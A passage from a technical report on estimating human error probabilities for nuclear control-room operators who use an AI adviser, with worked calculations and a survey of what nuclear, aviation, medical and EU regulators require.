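Even if the advice system never changes, operators who rarely diagnose faults themselves may become worse at it. Skogstad and colleagues warn of this loss of skill but give no rates for it.

Suppose u rises from 0.05 to 0.10 over several years. If the analyst keeps a at 0.30 and b at 0.02, the adviser's break-even error rate rises from 10.7% to 28.6%. The adviser appears more valuable because the operators now make more errors without it.

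Loss of skill would probably raise a and b too, because operators need to understand the plant to reject wrong advice. If wrong advice misleads the same share of operators who would otherwise have been right, a becomes 0.34. If right advice still prevents 60% of errors, b becomes 0.04. The overall probability of error is then

0.05 × 0.34 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.055

This is higher than the 0.05 before the plant installed the adviser, but switching the adviser off now would nearly double it, to 0.10. The analyst should therefore report both values of u, the original one to judge the adviser's long-term effect and the current one to decide whether to switch it off. On these assumptions, the adviser's long-term benefit disappears once the current value exceeds about 0.088.

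Operators rarely decide without advice, so analysts could not measure the change in u from the adviser's logs. They could measure it in regular simulator sessions with the adviser switched off, which might also help operators keep their skills. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level, the plant would need about 430 independent unaided trials before the change and as many after it. Several plants with the same adviser would probably have to pool their results.

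## Meeting regulators' expectations

Because they use probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear regulators often expect analysts to provide a human error probability (HEP). Aviation and medical regulators mainly ask for evidence that people can use a system safely. None of the documents described below explains how to calculate an HEP for an operator with an AI adviser.

### Where nuclear regulators expect a number

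In the United States, a plant that must have a PRA needs HEPs for it. The NRC requires companies with a combined licence, which covers building and running a reactor, to have a PRA and keep it up to date. Owners of older plants mostly use PRA by choice, for example to justify a plant change, and the NRC accepts the results as evidence.

If a PRA follows the industry standard and has passed a peer review, NRC staff can concentrate on its main assumptions and any concerns the reviewers raised instead of rechecking every value, as the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* explains. But the NRC may look more closely at novel methods, which would probably include any method for estimating a and b.

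The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish the standard for ordinary water-cooled reactors. According to ANS, the 2024 edition expanded only two requirements, both on HRA. One concerns performance-shaping factors and the other credit for recovery. Other reactor designs have their own standard, which the NRC endorsed for trial use in 2022, as it announced in *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard*. It reissued the trial guidance in 2026.

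The most detailed advice on human error probabilities (HEPs) is in the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis* (2005). It does not favour any method, and the NRC later evaluated the common methods in a separate report. Three of the recommendations in *Good Practices* matter most for decisions that operators make with AI advice.

Under the first, screening values for actions after an accident begins should be no lower than 0.1, and the analyst may assume complete dependence if the result is still acceptable. In the invented control room, complete dependence (a = 1) makes the adviser worse than having no adviser. But if the adviser were wrong in no more than 3% of events, the overall probability of error would stay below the 0.05 expected without advice. The plant could then show that the adviser helps without measuring a, although it would still need good values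 for b and u.

The second concerns commission errors in Swain's sense, meaning wrong or unnecessary actions. Analysts should at least check that a change to the plant has not made such errors more likely. The NRC tells them to assume that operators behave rationally, and to look for situations where wrong or misleading information leads a rational crew to the wrong action. A wrong recommendation from an AI adviser is an obvious example, so a plant that installs one has reason to analyse the adviser's mistakes even if it claims no benefit from the adviser.

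The third is a lower limit on the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence. Once the analyst has allowed for dependence, this probability should not fall below roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001. The limit does not cover the adviser's own failures. Suppose a plant claimed that its adviser was wrong once in 1,000 events, that the operator missed one in 100 of those mistakes, and that a supervisor missed one in ten of the mistakes the operator missed. The two human failures would have a combined probability of 0.001, well above the limit, but the plant would be claiming a probability of 0.000001 for all three failures together.

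### Where nuclear regulators ask for a design process or a test

The NRC also reviews how a company designs the operator's job. Its staff use a review model, NUREG-0711, whose twelve elements include task analysis, staffing, training and the treatment of important human actions. Stein notes that applicants must justify what they automate and show that operators can take over when the automation fails. For screens and controls, staff use O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which has sections on computer-based procedures, automation and degraded displays.

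The NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, finalised in 2026, require designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles". *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) explains how applicants can demonstrate this. In an integrated system validation, operators work through realistic normal and abnormal scenarios while observers check that workload and critical actions stay within acceptable limits. If the adviser is right in every scenario, the validation provides no evidence about a.

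An action's estimated human error probability can affect how thoroughly the NRC reviews a design. When a plant changes what its operators do, the NRC gives high-risk actions a detailed human factors review and low-risk actions little or none. An analyst who underestimates this probability could therefore reduce the scrutiny that might have exposed the mistake. The good-practices report warns against relying only on an action's importance in the probabilistic risk assessment, because a rough analysis can miss weaknesses in the plant.

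HEPs may soon matter more to regulators. Under a proposed rule, plants could use quantitative risk results to show that a change increases risk no more than minimally, according to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. The NRC hopes to have a final version ready for its commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027, POWER magazine reports. In the invented plant, the analyst's choice of a would determine whether there was any increase to assess. The adviser lowers the accident frequency from 0.00005 to 0.000034 a year if a is 0.30, but raises it to about 0.000053 if a is 0.67.

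### What nuclear regulators have written about AI

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US regulators, discusses an AI system that helps control-room operators make decisions. The regulators acknowledge that no standard specifically covers such a system. They would expect the plant to find the closest existing standards, identify what those leave out, and deal with the remaining risk, perhaps with a conventional system alongside the AI. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and acceptance by one of the three regulators would not bind the others.

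The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. They do not claim to know how to quantify the risk. One distinction they make is whether anyone can verify the AI's output before acting on it. In the control room, an operator with 20 minutes available has time to verify the recommendation, but an operator with 12 does not. The same AI adviser could therefore need different safeguards in different accidents.

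The NRC has also reviewed its own regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It concluded in 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, although some areas might need more guidance. Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors engineering among the gaps. (Since an executive order of September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications, as the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page explains.)

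In its general safety principles, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects plants to use HRA for human actions that are necessary for safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers HRA in its safety guide on PRA. Its newer report on AI, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), discusses human factors, risk assessment and explainability, but does not represent a consensus of the IAEA's member states.

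### Aviation: counting a reasonable task as certain

Aviation regulators set numerical limits for equipment failures but not for pilot errors. The FAA's guidance on aircraft systems, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024), states that quantifying crew errors is not feasible. If an evaluation shows that a crew can reasonably be expected to perform a task, the manufacturer may assume a probability of one that they will. If not, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

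Applied to the control room, this rule would set a to zero once an evaluation had found the instrument check reasonable, and the overall probability of error would be 0.019 instead of 0.034. The rule is simple and encourages manufacturers to improve a doubtful design instead of arguing over its HEP. But its results depend entirely on the evaluation. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once.

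The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. Applicants have to define how people and the AI share tasks, and give users explanations they can act on. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Neither document requires applicants to estimate a human error probability (HEP) for the pilot to get approval.

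### Medicine: tests with users and readers

The FDA's guidance on human factors (2016) asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, in which an error could cause serious harm. At least 15 representative users from each distinct user group then perform these tasks in realistic conditions. The manufacturer investigates why errors happened and whether a better design could prevent them.

A test with 15 users can reveal a confusing screen but cannot establish a low error rate. If none of them makes an error on a task, the true error rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

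The FDA has separate guidance, last revised in 2022, on clinical studies of software that marks suspicious features on medical images. These studies typically compare readers' accuracy with and without the software, as in the 50-reader mammography trial. They provide a and b only if the manufacturer also separates the cases the software got right from those it got wrong.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

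Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since even Skitka's students who had learned about it followed many of the wrong instructions. The Act also requires developers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, which is evidence about q, but it doesn't require them to declare how often users accept the system's mistakes.

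Bye asks when a plant could claim to have met the oversight requirement, and whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". Stein gives a military example of oversight that existed only in name. In 2003, Patriot missile operators acted on wrong automatic classifications and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system and training that put too little emphasis on independent checks.

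A July 2026 amendment postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

| Authority | Document | Date | What the applicant must show | Is an HEP asked for? |
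|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 10 CFR 50.71(h) | In force | An up-to-date PRA, for combined licences | Yes, as part of the PRA |
| ASME and ANS | PRA standard RA-S-1.1 | 2024 | A PRA that meets the technical requirements, including those on HRA | Yes |
| NRC | HRA good practices | 2005 | Defined events, justified values, dependence and uncertainty | Yes, where the practices apply |
| NRC | NUREG-0711, Revision 3 | 2012 | A sound human factors programme | No |
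| NRC | 10 CFR 53.730(a) | 2026 | State-of-the-art human factors design | No |
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | AI principles | 2024 | Nothing binding, but a gap analysis is expected | No |
| UK ONR | Safety Assessment Principles | 2014 | Analysis of human actions necessary for safety | Where the plant's PRA needs one |
| IAEA | Report on AI in nuclear power | 2025 | Nothing binding | No |
| FAA | AC 25.1309-1B | 2024 | That crews can reasonably perform the task | No, success is assumed |
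| EASA | AI guidance, Issue 2, and NPA 2025-07 | 2024, 2025 | Task sharing, explanations and human factors | No |
| FDA | Human factors guidance | 2016 | That users can perform critical tasks safely | No |
| FDA | Guidance on image-marking software | 2022 | Readers' accuracy with and without the software | No, but error rates are measured |
| European Union | AI Act, Article 14 | 2024, amended 2026 | That people can oversee and override the system | No |

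### What an assessor would look for

An assessor would first look for a failure event that does not depend on the adviser, such as "cooling not restored within 20 minutes". The event should also belong to a particular accident sequence, and the analysis should cover errors in both diagnosis and execution.

Each value then needs a source. For a, the submission might cite the simulator trial with 20 licensed operators and explain how much weight the analyst gave to published experiments. A value from SPAR-H or another method needs the rating it was based on and the reason for that rating, since different methods can give very different answers. The NRC wants enough documentation for a knowledgeable reviewer to reproduce the analysis at least approximately. If the advice comes from a language model, this would mean keeping the answers that operators saw.

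The values should also make sense together. If a is lower than u, they imply that wrong advice makes operators more reliable. That is possible, but an assessor would expect the plant to provide evidence.

Analysts need to give a physical or psychological reason for the dependence level they assign. The NRC tells them to look for links such as shared cues and a mindset that carries over from one action to the next, both of which can connect an AI adviser with an operator. If the submission uses THERP's moderate level, the analyst should explain why the high level does not apply and list any sensors that the adviser and the operator share.

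A sensitivity table shows whether the conclusion survives other plausible values. For the control room, with b = 0.02, it would look like this:

| Adviser's error rate (q) | a = 0.20 | a = 0.30 | a = 0.45 | a = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.063 | 0.085 |

Three of the 12 results are worse than the 0.05 obtained without advice. An assessor would ask what evidence rules out those three, and would want a similar check on b. Raising b from 0.02 to 0.04 in the original example gives 0.053, so a small error in b can also reverse the conclusion.

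Finally, the submission should state the conditions and range of q for which the estimate holds, and what would require a new analysis, much as a predetermined change control plan does for medical AI.

Assessors who use AI to review a submission face the same problem as the operators. Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form a first judgement on important findings before seeing the AI's output. He also suggests occasionally inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

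### Should regulators require a number?

The main argument for requiring a human error probability (HEP) is that regulators rely on assumptions about human error even when nobody writes them down. The FAA avoids estimating crew error, but assuming that crews always succeed means assuming an HEP of zero. If Boeing had needed to defend a figure for pilots' responses on the 737 MAX, reviewers might have questioned its basis sooner.

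A numerical estimate of reliability also makes it possible to compare the plant with and without the adviser. A company can follow a good design process and still produce an adviser that makes operators less reliable, like the accurate but distrusted one in an earlier example. A review of the design process might have revealed the distrust, but it could not have shown that the plant would do better without the adviser.

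The argument against is that a number can make weak evidence look strong. "0.034" looks like a precise measurement, although the published experiments alone are consistent with anything from 0.029 to 0.053. In a PRA, the software multiplies this figure by equipment failure rates that may come from far better data, and people who read only the final accident frequency may not see the difference. A plant under pressure to produce a low number could also choose the method or rating that gives one.

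Reporting a range reduces the first problem but not the second, because an analyst can also choose a favourable range. Stein recommends that AI systems used in safety reviews present their assumptions and sensitivities as main results instead of footnotes. The same rule would suit HEPs. An assessor could then reject a poor assumption without proposing a better number.

Regulators could also ask for an upper bound instead of a precise estimate. To approve the control-room adviser, they need to know whether the overall probability of error is below 0.05, which requires only that a be below 0.62 if q and b keep their original values. If 15 operators each received one wrong recommendation and none erred, a would probably be below 0.18, which is low enough. But the test would also have to include right advice. Even if operators made no errors after 15 right recommendations, b could still be as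 high as 0.18, and operators who erred that often after right advice would be much less reliable than operators with no adviser.
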